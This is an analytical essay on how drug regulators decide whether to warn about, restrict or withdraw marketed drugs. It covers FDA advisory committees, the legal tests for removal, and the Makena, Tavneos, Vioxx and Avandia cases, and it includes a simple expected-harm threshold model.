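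The FDA's agreement with an advisory committee doesn't prove that the committee influenced its decision. The committee's members and the FDA's staff look at the same evidence, and the FDA writes the questions and much of the background material. The 2007 vote on Avandia, for example, matched what the Office of New Drugs already thought.

### What a meeting adds and what it costs

A meeting puts evidence and arguments on the public record. The 2001 meeting, for example, made public the full count of heart attacks in VIGOR. In 2010 anyone could read the FDA reviewers' conflicting opinions on Avandia. In BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, the observer Grossman points out that people who think the FDA made a mistake can often turn to the committee's transcript.

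The main drawback is delay. Eleven months passed between the safety office's memo of October 2009 and the restriction of Avandia, and about seven of them fell between Woodcock's order and the meeting. The wait was partly useful, since Nissen's updated meta-analysis and Graham's Medicare study both came out in June 2010, but patients kept taking the drug meanwhile. The FDA can bring a meeting forward by more than three months, as it did in 2007.

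A vote can also give the agency political cover for a decision it already favours, especially if the agency chooses a question that hides the members' reservations. The members' reasons are therefore more useful than the vote count. On Bextra, the FDA reached a defensible decision by taking the minority's arguments seriously.

### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

Daval's group found that FDA advisory committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to eight in 2021. After a partial recovery, the FDA held 29 meetings in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Meetings about drugs fell by 72% in 2025. The 14 include meetings on approvals and on products other than drugs, so probably a handful at most concerned the safety of drugs already on sale. At least one meeting, in May 2025,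 dealt with opioids (GAO, 2026).

In April 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, limited the role of drug company employees on advisory committees, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. That spring the FDA also laid off most or all of the staff who organised meetings on drugs, though it called some back, according to Citeline's *Recent And Upcoming FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*. In September George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug center, said he wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

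In July 2025 the FDA took an important safety question, the boxed warnings for hormone therapy, to an "expert panel" instead of an advisory committee. Daval and Kesselheim, quoted by RAPS, objected that the panellists presented their own views in turn without being asked to deliberate together or make a recommendation. Makary later said that the decision to remove the warnings was "based on" this panel. Such a public discussion can still bring out useful evidence, but without a common question or a vote, nobody can tell how many of the experts supported the decision.

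Ordinary committees returned in spring 2026 after a gap of about nine months. In July, one met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The FDA had therefore not adopted Tidmarsh's proposal to give up votes on individual products.

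## Meeting the legal test for removal

An advisory committee can't take a drug off the market. In the United States, the FDA usually begins by asking the company to withdraw the drug, as it did with Bextra. If the company refuses, the FDA must establish one of the grounds in section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and offer a hearing. The drug normally stays on sale during this process. BioSpace reported that the FDA rarely forces a withdrawal and that doing so can take years. In a case involving certain women's health drugs, the agency seemed to reach a decision after 23 years, then postponed it by three months.

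### Who has to prove what

Before approval, the sponsor must show that the drug is safe for its proposed use and supply "substantial evidence" that it works. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA can reject a drug because the sponsor's evidence falls short, without having to show that the drug is dangerous or ineffective.

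After approval, the FDA needs a reason to act. Section 505(e) contains four main grounds, along with one about missing patent information.

| Ground | What the FDA must find |
|---|---|
| 505(e)(1) | Experience or data show that the drug is "unsafe for use" as approved |
| 505(e)(2) | New evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe" |
| 505(e)(3) | New information, taken together with the old, leaves "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug works |
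| 505(e)(5) | The application contains "any untrue statement of a material fact" |

The first ground requires evidence of danger, while the second requires only new evidence that undermines the original case for safety. The second is much easier to meet when trials disagree, as they did over Avandia.

When the FDA argues that a drug is no longer shown to be safe or effective, it has the burden of production, the duty to put forward enough evidence to raise an issue. To meet it, the FDA must bring new evidence that casts serious doubt on the drug. The company then has the burden of persuasion, which means it must convince whoever decides and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This is because the FDA's hearing rules put that burden on whoever claims that the drug is safe or effective, in a withdrawal as in an approval. Those rules do not cover untrue statements, so the FDA presumably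 has to prove those itself.

In 2004, David Graham complained that uncertainty counts against the company before approval and against the critics afterwards. This is therefore only partly right as a description of the law, because the company still has to defend its drug after approval. But the FDA has to start the process, and patients keep taking the drug while the two sides argue.

To get a hearing, a company must present specific facts that raise "a genuine and substantial issue of fact". Otherwise, the commissioner can rule without one. In its defence of Tavneos, Amgen (2026) cited a 2025 appeals court decision, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals v. FDA*, which held that the agency cannot refuse a hearing just because it disagrees with the company's experts. If their evidence is specific and reasoned, the agency must hold a hearing to settle the dispute. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions,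 but it probably also lets a company with credible experts prolong almost any case.

The one fast route is for the US health secretary to declare a drug an "imminent hazard" to public health, suspend its approval immediately, and hold the hearing afterwards. A secretary has used this power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. A disputed increase in heart attacks would probably not qualify.

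### The powers of 2007 and the European test

When safety concerns about Vioxx emerged, the FDA had to negotiate new warnings with the sponsor. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency three powers short of removal. It can order a label change when new safety information appears, after giving the sponsor 30 days to propose new wording or object. It can require a study of a serious risk if adverse event reports and existing patient data would not be enough to assess it. It can also impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which may limit who gets the drug. Companies that do not comply can be fined.

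These powers help only if the FDA uses them and companies carry out what it requires. When the agency approved Tavneos in 2021, it required a further safety study, partly to examine liver injury. More than four years later, only 21 of the planned 300 patients had enrolled. Amgen says it proposed adding a rare and sometimes fatal liver disease to the label in April 2024. It says the FDA asked for more information six months later and then did nothing until it issued a public warning in March 2026. Amgen changed the label on its own that May.

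European Union authorities can revoke a drug's authorisation if the drug is harmful, does not work, or has an unfavourable benefit-risk balance. The last ground lets them consider a doubtful benefit and a moderate risk together. The EMA's committee did this with Tavneos, concluding that the benefits no longer demonstrably outweighed the risks, according to Gesund.at's *CHMP empfiehlt Widerruf der EU-Zulassung von Avacopan* (2026). American reviewers also weigh benefits against risks, but the FDA must still base its case on one of the grounds in the statute.

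### Makena

Makena, a hormone injection, was supposed to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on early evidence on the condition that the company later confirms the benefit. In the original trial of 463 women, 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Birth before 37 weeks was a surrogate measure for the babies' health.

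The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women and reported in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common on Makena and on placebo (11.0% and 11.5%), and the babies were no healthier. In October of that year, the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and a year later the agency's drug center formally proposed it. Covis, which by then owned Makena, objected that many of the women in PROLONG came from Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the Americans who used the drug.

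The FDA granted a hearing in August 2021 and held it in October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on the market. The agency issued its final decision in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal and about four years after the trial failed.

Makena should have been easy to withdraw because it had accelerated approval. The law allows the FDA to withdraw such a drug if its confirmatory trial fails, so the agency did not have to show that Makena was dangerous. The company's objection was reasonable to test, since a drug may work only in women at high risk. But the hearing took place 14 months after the FDA decided to hold it, and in the meantime pregnant women kept receiving injections that had failed their confirmatory trial. In December 2022 Congress simplified the procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval, but not drugs with ordinary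 approval, such as Tavneos.

### Tavneos and the nine patients

Tavneos (avacopan) treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys or lungs. Standard treatment includes steroids such as prednisone, which can cause diabetes, fractures and other serious problems. The FDA approved Tavneos in October 2021 based on one main trial, ADVOCATE, run by a small company called ChemoCentryx. Amgen bought the company a year later.

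ADVOCATE compared Tavneos with a tapering course of prednisone in 331 patients, all of whom also took other drugs to suppress the immune system. The FDA had told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that Tavneos would have to beat prednisone on sustained remission, which meant no active disease at week 26 or week 52 and no relapse in between. According to the application, it did, with a p-value of 0.0132. Even so, the advisory committee voted only 10 to 8 that the benefits justified the risks, and the FDA's primary reviewers recommended against approval. Their superiors overruled them, partly because of the result at week 52.

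On 29 May 2025, shareholders suing ChemoCentryx for fraud filed an expert report by Marc Walton, a physician. The report revealed an earlier analysis that the FDA had never seen. The agency asked Amgen for an explanation and the original emails, and later described the events in a Federal Register notice.

On 5 November 2019, the contractor managing the trial's data locked the database, which should have prevented further changes, and let a few ChemoCentryx employees see which drug each patient had taken. Three days later, the employees learned that Tavneos had failed to beat prednisone (p = 0.1025). The company's chief medical officer, Pirow Bekker, asked for an urgent check, writing, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here". The contractor found nothing wrong.

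Bekker and the director of biostatistics, Huibin Yue, then searched for patients whom the trial's adjudicators might have wrongly counted as not in remission. They chose nine, six on Tavneos and three on prednisone. Before sending the cases for a new ruling, they had a consultant recalculate the result with five of the Tavneos patients counted as in sustained remission, which made it statistically significant. The chair of the adjudication committee, who did not know which drug each patient had taken, then reclassified five of the Tavneos patients. None of the three prednisone patients could have affected the week 52 result, since two had left the trial early and the third had taken too many steroids. ChemoCentryx locked the database again on 20 November and sent the FDA only the second analysis.

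On 16 January 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, and on 28 January the company refused, as BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos* reported. The agency sent its formal proposal on 27 April (FDA, *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing*, 2026) and published it three days later.

The formal grounds for removing Tavneos are a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness and untrue statements in the application. Safety is not a formal ground, although the notice includes 76 cases of liver injury, with eight deaths, that the drug had possibly or probably caused by October 2024. The FDA treats these injuries as an aggravating factor because the drug has no demonstrated benefit to outweigh them. Amgen points out that the most serious cases came mainly from Japan.

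### Amgen's reply

In its submission of 23 July 2026, Amgen argued that ChemoCentryx had corrected real mistakes. Some patients had taken steroids for other conditions, which the trial's rules allowed, and the adjudicators had wrongly counted this against them. The contractor had flagged four of the nine cases in October 2019, before anyone at the company saw the results.

This is a fair point, but only two of those four were among the five patients who changed the result at week 52. Bekker himself had classed another of the five as a treatment failure before he knew which drug the patient was taking. Even if every correction was right, ChemoCentryx had looked for mistakes mainly among patients counted as failures, so it could have missed patients wrongly counted as successes and still got the total wrong.

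Amgen also paid for a better check, in which the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed all 331 patients without knowing their treatment or the previous rulings. The institute, which had earlier reviewed the RECORD trial of Avandia, agreed with four of the five changes at week 52.

| Analysis of sustained remission at week 52 | Advantage of Tavneos over prednisone (95% confidence interval) | Two-sided p-value |
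|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | Probably 8 to 10 percentage points | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | 12.5 points (2.6 to 22.3) | 0.0132 |
| Duke, 2026 | 9.8 points (−0.3 to 19.9) | About 0.056 |

The first advantage is an estimate based on the p-value and on five patients being about 3% of the Tavneos group. Amgen reported Duke's p-value as 0.0282 on a one-sided test with a threshold of 0.025. Doubling it makes it comparable with the others, which have a threshold of 0.05.

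The FDA had said in advance that no new analysis could rescue the trial, because each one creates another chance of a false positive. Robert Gibbons, a statistician who gave evidence for Amgen, replied that this concern does not apply to an independent review of the same patients. The FDA's objection is strong when a company reanalyses its data until it likes the answer, but weaker when a blinded review covers every patient, especially as Amgen had sent the agency the plan beforehand. But the two analyses that did not depend on hand-picked patients both failed to show that Tavneos was better than prednisone.

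Amgen therefore relies mainly on the claim that Tavneos is no worse than prednisone and spares patients most of the steroids. Duke's results met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, which allowed Tavneos to be up to 20 percentage points worse. Median steroid exposure was more than 80% lower with Tavneos. Amgen notes that the FDA approved rituximab for the same disease in 2011 on this kind of evidence, with the same margin. It also cites studies of patients in ordinary practice, though these are open to confounding.

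The company's best argument is non-inferiority, because taking fewer steroids would benefit patients even if Tavneos didn't produce more remissions. But the FDA had specifically asked for evidence of superiority. Patients in the trial could also take extra steroids for other conditions and still count as in remission, which makes it harder to tell how much of the effect came from Tavneos.

The dispute over the second ground is about what "untrue" means. The application gave 20 November as the date of the database lock and said that treatment assignments had stayed hidden from the study team until the lock. Amgen argues that the law covers only false statements, not omissions, and that Congress wrote "false or misleading" elsewhere when it wanted a broader rule. It also complains that the FDA added this ground only after the company refused to withdraw the drug. The argument about omissions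 may excuse ChemoCentryx's silence about the failed analysis, but it does not explain the statement about treatment assignments. That statement was true of the 5 November lock but not of the 20 November lock, the only one the application mentioned. Amgen itself called it "unfortunate" that ChemoCentryx had not told the FDA about the changes.

Amgen asked the FDA to rule in its favour or hold a hearing before an advisory committee. In early September, Tavneos was still on sale in the United States, although British and EU regulators had acted against it, according to BioSpace's *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK*. On 3 November 2026, 17 months after the Walton report, Amgen (2026) reported quarterly sales of $105 million for the drug and said it was still in discussions with the FDA.

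### Should removal be harder than approval?

One reason for a heavier burden on removal is that patients have come to depend on the drug. About 3,500 Americans were taking Tavneos in February 2026, and a patient group told the FDA that withdrawal "would cause serious, lasting harm". Unlike refusing to approve a new drug, withdrawal can disrupt a treatment that is working, and a patient with vasculitis who relapses may lose a kidney.

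Mistaken removals are also hard to undo. Doctors switch to other drugs, and trials that might have settled the question stop, as TIDE did for Avandia. A high standard of evidence protects patients from losing a drug because of early risk estimates that later shrink. It also gives companies some assurance that one disputed study will not wipe out their investment. Without that assurance, they might develop fewer drugs.

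Approval often provides little evidence about the risk in dispute. With Vioxx, there was no earlier finding of long-term safety to defer to. A drug on sale also has many more users than it had in trials, so each month of delay puts more people at risk.

Amgen earns money from Tavneos while the process continues. The drug brought in $459 million in 2025, 92% of it in the United States, or about $35 million a month there. Amgen may believe in the drug, but it has little financial reason to hurry.

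A single heavy burden would also treat drugs with many alternatives like drugs with none.

### A threshold for removal

A simple calculation shows how certain a regulator should be before it removes a drug. Let $p$ be the probability that the suspected harm is real, $B$ the benefit patients lose if the regulator removes the drug and the signal was false, and $H$ the net harm that removal avoids if the signal was true. Removal has an expected gain of $pH$ and an expected loss of $(1-p)B$. It is the better choice when

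$$pH>(1-p)B,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

The invented painkiller has a million users and would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year if the danger is real. Suppose that losing the drug would harm patients, through pain and the side effects of its substitutes, as much as 1,000 heart attacks a year. Then $B$ is 1,000. Removing the drug takes away that benefit even if the danger is real, so $H$ is 5,000 minus 1,000, or 4,000. The threshold is 1,000/5,000, so the regulator should remove the drug if there is more than a 20% chance that the signal is true.

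| Benefit lost, B | Net harm avoided, H | Remove if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

Requiring 95% certainty before removing a drug assumes that a mistaken removal is 19 times as bad as a mistaken decision to keep it. That is hard to defend for an arthritis drug with many alternatives. If Prescrire was right that Mediator had no proven benefit, the certainty needed to remove it was close to zero. If $B$ is greater than 5,000, $H$ is negative, and the painkiller should stay on sale even if it definitely causes heart attacks.

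A low threshold does not justify removing drugs on a first case report. If only one such report in 20 is right, $p$ starts at 5%. To raise it to 20%, the regulator needs further evidence that is almost five times as likely to appear if the drug is harmful as if it is not. The formula also compares removal only with doing nothing. If a trial could settle the question within months, or a restriction could protect the patients at highest risk, either might be better than removing the drug or doing nothing.

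With Tavneos the main uncertainty is whether the drug works, so $p$ becomes the probability that it does not. If Duke's estimate is right, treating 1,000 patients with Tavneos for a year produces about 98 more sustained remissions than prednisone does. Amgen's worldwide figure for serious liver events is about 31 per 1,000 patient-years. Suppose the drug causes all of these events and each is as bad as losing one remission. Then $B$ is 98 minus 31, or 67, and $H$ is 31, so the FDA should remove Tavneos only if it is at least 68% sure that the drug doesn't work. If a liver event is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 37%. Counting the benefit of taking fewer steroids would raise both thresholds, as would a lower rate of liver injury among Americans. People who agree on the evidence could still disagree about removal because they weigh liver injuries against remissions differently.

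The formula also leaves out the FDA's argument about deception. The agency warned that if Tavneos stayed on sale, other companies would have an incentive to mislead it and, if caught, ask for another chance to analyse their data. The resulting harm would fall on future patients taking other drugs, who are not counted in $B$ or $H$. Preventing that harm could justify removing Tavneos even if the drug probably helps the people who take it now.

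## Choosing between a warning, a restriction and withdrawal

A regulator can warn doctors about a drug or limit who gets it without withdrawing it. Stricter measures don't always reduce a drug's use more than milder ones. The new Vioxx label of 2002 had little visible effect on sales, whereas American prescriptions for Avandia fell by about three quarters after the warnings of 2007, before the FDA restricted the drug.

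### Why the Vioxx label had little effect

A warning does patients little harm, because anyone who needs the drug can still get it. But it works only if doctors notice and believe it. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) draws on more than 20,000 pages of Merck documents to show how the company weakened the warning on Vioxx. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote the memo for his party's members of a House committee.

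The FDA first proposed a label warning that people at risk of heart attacks should use Vioxx with caution, and that heart attacks in the VIGOR trial were five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. Merck resisted for about six months. The final label put the heart findings under "precautions", a less prominent heading than "warnings". It left out a graph the FDA had wanted, which showed the risk growing with longer use, and described the significance of the findings as "unknown".

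In September 2003, when research funded by Merck linked Vioxx to more heart attacks than Celebrex, Merck told its sales representatives not to bring the study up. If a doctor asked about it, they were to point out that the label called the significance of the heart findings unknown. Waxman had no comparable documents from other companies, so these methods may have been normal for the industry.

American pharmacies dispensed more than 19 million Vioxx prescriptions in 2000, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. In 2003, the first full year with the new label, worldwide sales were still $2.5 billion. Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, counted prescriptions under Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Prescriptions for COX-2 drugs, the class that includes Vioxx, went from 7.9 million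 in 2001 to 8.0 million in 2002 and 7.5 million in 2003. Vioxx may have lost some prescriptions to Bextra, which joined the class in 2002, but doctors clearly kept prescribing COX-2 drugs.

### How far Avandia fell before its restriction

Use of Avandia was already falling before the public alarm. Cohen, Rabbani and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Glitazone Use Among Office-Based Physicians in the U.S., 2003–2009*, found that it fell by 16% a year from February 2005 to January 2007, while use of pioglitazone rose by 14% a year. Some doctors had probably noticed the early signals. The FDA issued a safety alert on the day Nissen's analysis appeared in May 2007, and the boxed warning followed in November.

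| Place and measure | Earlier level | Later level | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, monthly doctor visits by patients on Avandia | 420,000 (February 2007) | 130,000 (May 2008) | 69% |
| US, monthly prescriptions | 1.3 million (January 2007) | 317,000 (June 2009) | 76% |
| Australia, daily doses per 1,000 people | 1.96 (January 2007) | under 0.50 (May 2009) | over 74% |
| Canada, monthly patients, with the peak set at 100 | 100 (May 2007) | 42 (December 2009) | 58% |

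The visit counts come from Cohen and colleagues, and the prescription counts from a study that Tanaka (2010) described in *Additional safeguards needed for diabetes drug*. The Australian figures are from Niyomnaitham, Page and colleagues (2014), *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia*. Rawson and Ross Terres (2013), both GlaxoSmithKline employees, compiled the Canadian figures in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

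The FDA's alert and Nissen's paper came out together, so nobody can separate their effects. But use of the drug could clearly fall a lot without formal action. Canadian use fell by 26% in the five months before the authorities there narrowed the drug's approved uses in November 2007. In Australia, use began to fall months before the national regulator issued its first warning that December. Niyomnaitham and colleagues found no statistically significant further effect from that warning or any later one. But this is weak evidence that those warnings were useless, because the confidence interval for the December warning ran from a 38-point drop in the monthly rate of change to a 28-point rise.

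Doctors probably reacted more strongly to Avandia than to Vioxx because the message was clearer and they had a close substitute in pioglitazone. Newspapers had a single striking figure on Avandia from Nissen's analysis, whereas doctors read on Vioxx's official label that nobody knew what the heart attacks meant.

### Which patients stop after a warning

AHRQ's *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes* summarises a review of 49 studies of FDA warnings. Advice to run extra tests on patients had little effect, or only a brief one. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together did change practice, though often months or years later. When the FDA advised against a drug for one group of patients, use in that group often dropped sharply, but it also dropped somewhat among patients not at risk. Nearly half of the studies concerned three drugs or drug classes, including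 Avandia's class, so the pattern may not hold for every medicine.

The warnings about Avandia did little to shift its use away from the patients in most danger. Cohen and colleagues found that about a third of its users had heart disease, high blood pressure or a related condition, both before and after the alert. The response also varied by region. Tanaka reports that its use differed twofold between parts of the United States before the alert and threefold afterwards. Chicago Booth describes a similar widening of regional differences within the health system for American veterans, where doctors earn salaries and follow common guidelines.

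A warning can also do harm by frightening people away from treatment. In *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Howell reports on a 2024 review of the FDA's antidepressant warnings about suicidal thoughts in young people. The review concluded that the warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased drug poisonings and suicides. Such trends can have other causes, but the possible harm is serious because the warnings were meant to prevent suicide.

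There is milder evidence of the same problem with Avandia. *FDA Warning and Removal of Rosiglitazone From VA National Formulary* (2013) followed 95,539 veterans who were taking the drug in April 2007. HbA1c, a percentage that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, rose by 0.46 points in patients who stopped Avandia and received no replacement, by 0.12 points in those who received one, and not at all in those who stayed on the drug. Some experts consider a change of 0.5 points medically important. The patients were not randomly assigned, but the result somewhat supports von Eschenbach's fear that an early warning would worsen blood sugar control.

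### What a restriction adds

Health systems can restrict a drug without waiting for the regulator. On 4 October 2007 the Department of Veterans Affairs took Avandia off its list of standard drugs and asked doctors to discuss with each patient whether to continue. Judging by the rates in the veterans study, about 7% of the remaining users stopped taking it each month before the FDA's alert, 11% after it and 15% after the removal. The boxed warning of November 2007 may explain part of the last increase.

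The removal also made switching easier. After the FDA's alert, only 22.5% of the veterans who stopped Avandia received a replacement. After the removal, 37.8% did, mainly because doctors could now prescribe pioglitazone to these patients without a special request. A restriction with a readily available substitute can therefore leave fewer patients untreated than a warning alone.

Rules announced in November 2010 required Canadian doctors to obtain written consent from every patient on Avandia. Iczkovitz, Dhalla and Ross Terres (2015), in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, estimated that the number of patients fell from 43,774 in January 2011 to 6,349 in December 2012, a drop of 85%. If the number had kept falling at the previous year's rate, it would only have halved.

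The American restriction of September 2010 had an even larger effect. About 600,000 Americans were taking Avandia at the time, according to Scientific American's *Avandia restricted in U.S., banned in Europe*. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, said some patients felt that they could not tolerate other diabetes drugs and that Avandia worked for them. The new programme required doctors to document that each patient qualified. By 2013 only a few thousand were still enrolled, according to Evidence-Based Diabetes Management.

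The FDA's 2010 restrictions on rosiglitazone (Avandia) were close to a withdrawal. "Rosiglitazone is basically dead," Nissen said in Endocrine Today's *FDA restricts rosiglitazone use* (2010), and he welcomed the result. Nobody has shown that the few thousand patients who stayed on the drug were the ones who needed it most, and the paperwork could have discouraged some who did. The limits took effect only in November 2011, 14 months after the FDA announced them.

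### What patients took instead

A withdrawal works faster than a warning or a restriction. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that an unusually high rate of heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals disappeared within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal. The timing is consistent with the withdrawal being the cause, but two hospitals are too few to prove it.

The benefit of a withdrawal depends on what patients take instead. Among Vioxx patients who stayed on prescription painkillers, two thirds switched to another COX-2 drug and one third to an older anti-inflammatory, according to California Healthline's *Number of COX-2 Inhibitor Prescriptions Decreased by 43% in 2004*. Many therefore moved to Celebrex, which soon received a boxed warning, or to Bextra, which left the market about six months after Vioxx.

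The older drugs have dangers too. Going by the VIGOR results, moving 1,000 patients from Vioxx to naproxen would lead each year to about 24 more ulcers, bleeds and similar events, and roughly five fewer heart attacks. Those patients had rheumatoid arthritis and took a high dose of Vioxx, so the balance would differ for others.

Some patients stopped taking prescription painkillers altogether. Between 2003 and 2005, Medicaid prescriptions for COX-2 drugs fell by 5.0 million, while those for older anti-inflammatories, aspirin-type drugs and other painkillers rose by only 4.0 million. Collins and colleagues suggest that some people overreacted and lost a treatment that was helping them. Others may never have needed a prescription painkiller, and the Medicaid figures don't show how many patients were in each group.

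Most of the benefit of stopping Avandia depended on switching to pioglitazone, which had a better record on heart attacks. But when the FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, it was already examining early results that linked pioglitazone to bladder cancer. In June 2011 France temporarily withdrew pioglitazone, and other regulators issued warnings. Prescriptions then fell by 17% in Australia and 24% in Britain, according to *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*. Niyomnaitham and colleagues estimated that about three in 1,000 users developed bladder cancer, though the drug could have caused only some of these cases. Choosing pioglitazone over Avandia was still reasonable, but regulators were comparing a risk they had studied closely with one they had only begun to investigate.

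### Why companies withdraw drugs or hold out

Merck lost about $26 billion in market value in early trading on the day it withdrew Vioxx, according to PBS. That was more than ten years of the drug's sales, so investors probably also expected lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

Keeping Vioxx on sale could have cost Merck even more. After the APPROVe trial, a patient who had a heart attack could argue that Merck had sold the drug knowing it was more dangerous than a placebo. A label describing the trial would have driven many patients to competing painkillers anyway. Merck could also present itself as responsible by acting before the FDA did.

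Unlike Merck, GlaxoSmithKline chose not to withdraw its drug, Avandia. Avandia had brought in $3.2 billion in 2006, and the company could cite RECORD in its defence, whereas Merck's own placebo trial had found that Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk. Withdrawing Avandia might also have looked like an admission in court. GlaxoSmithKline stopped promoting the drug in 2010 but continued to call it safe and effective when used appropriately.

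A company therefore has more reason to resist withdrawing a drug when the evidence is disputed and patients have few alternatives, as is the case with Tavneos. Regulators cannot rely on voluntary withdrawal in such cases, even though forced removal takes longest in them.

### Whether a removed drug comes back

A regulator can in theory reverse any of these measures, but neither Vioxx nor Avandia recovered. Merck never brought Vioxx back, although a narrow majority of the FDA's advisers favoured allowing it on the market in 2005. When the FDA lifted most of the limits on Avandia in November 2013, experts told Evidence-Based Diabetes Management that it would make little practical difference. The drug's reputation was ruined, patients could now take newer kinds of diabetes medicine, and American prescribing did not recover.

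Most patients had stopped taking Avandia before the restriction began, so the restriction was not the only reason its use did not recover. A warning can be as hard to undo as a restriction if it persuades doctors to switch patients to other drugs. Drugs without good substitutes probably have a better chance of returning, as natalizumab did. Regulators therefore cannot assume they can correct a mistaken alarm later, even if they choose the mildest measure.

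### Matching the measure to the risk

The invented painkiller has a million users, causes 5,000 extra heart attacks a year if the danger is real, and provides a benefit as valuable as preventing 1,000 heart attacks a year. Suppose that 100,000 users have no good alternative and receive 80% of that benefit. If only they can take the drug, the other patients lose a benefit equivalent to preventing 200 heart attacks a year, but avoid 4,500 heart attacks a year if the danger is real. Restricting the drug is therefore better than doing nothing if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 200/4,500, or about 4%, compared with 20% for withdrawal.

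The restriction is also better than withdrawal, even if the danger is certain, because the drug would cause 500 heart attacks among the remaining users but give them a benefit equivalent to preventing 800. This advantage depends on reaching the right patients quickly. If the restriction took 14 months to set up, as Avandia's did, and nobody stopped taking the drug in the meantime, the other 900,000 users would have 5,250 extra heart attacks. The regulator could avoid most of these by suspending the drug until the restriction was ready.

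Warnings and restrictions are most useful when doctors can tell which patients should stop taking the drug. If all users had the same risk and the same benefit, whatever justified taking it away from one patient would justify taking it away from all of them.

A warning is the better choice when the likely harm is small, or when doctors and patients can take a specific step to prevent it, such as avoiding a dangerous combination of drugs. It is a poor choice if safety depends on regular tests that doctors tend not to run. The regulator needs to check prescriptions within months of issuing a warning and move to a stronger measure if the patients at risk are still taking the drug.

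A restriction suits a drug that a small, identifiable group needs, if someone can enforce the limits. Withdrawal is better when no such group exists, the harm is severe and unpredictable, and patients can switch to something at least as good. Bextra met all three conditions in 2005.

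## Why regulators with the same evidence decide differently

Regulators can agree that a drug probably causes harm and still choose different measures. The EMA and the FDA did so with Avandia, announcing their decisions simultaneously on 23 September 2010. More recently, regulators have chosen different measures for obeticholic acid, a liver drug, and avacopan (Tavneos).

### Avandia in Europe and the United States

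The FDA and the EMA had shared their data and described the risk in similar terms. Kristina Dunder, who led the EMA committee's work on Avandia, put the increase in cardiovascular events at 20% to 40%, according to The Hospitalist's *EMA Suspends Rosiglitazone; Defends Time Taken*. Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* quotes a memo by Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug center. She called the evidence "not robust or consistent", but saw several worrying signals and nothing reliable to refute them.

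The agencies disagreed about whether any patients still needed the drug. Woodcock thought some did, because other drugs failed to control their blood sugar and they could not take pioglitazone, for example after bladder cancer. She also wanted existing patients to be able to stay on Avandia if they understood the risk. The FDA's leaders thought a new label would not be enough, because it could not ensure that only suitable patients got the drug (I.M. Matters' *Rosiglitazone restricted to patients who can't take other drugs* (2010)).

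The EMA's committee could find no group of patients who should keep taking Avandia, according to the EMA's *Assessment report for AVAGLIM* (2010), which covers all products containing Avandia's active ingredient. Everyone with type 2 diabetes has a raised risk of heart disease, so there was no low-risk group to restrict the drug to. The committee's diabetes experts saw no unique benefit over pioglitazone. Existing limits were also failing. In British family doctors' records from April 2008 to November 2009, about 8% of Avandia users had a heart condition that should have ruled the drug out, and another 9% had heart disease that the label did not yet exclude. GlaxoSmithKline offered to accept tighter prescribing rules and to limit Avandia to use with metformin, but the committee considered this unworkable.

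The choice between restricting and withdrawing a drug depends heavily on identifying patients who have no good alternative. Restricting the invented painkiller was better than withdrawing it only because 100,000 users were in that position. Without such patients, withdrawing it would be better whenever the danger is more than 20% likely.

Officials gave a simpler explanation. *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill* (Perrone, 2010) reported that Margaret Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, pointed to her agency's unique powers to restrict access. Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, cited different laws, health systems and starting points, since Europe had already limited the drug's use. These reasons are partly convincing. The British records showed that doctors ignored a label, but this does not mean they would ignore an American programme that required paperwork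 for every patient. However, legal powers cannot explain why one agency believed that some patients needed Avandia and the other did not. Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012) noted this difference in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA. What should we learn?* and concluded that the weighing of benefits and risks seemed mainly subjective.

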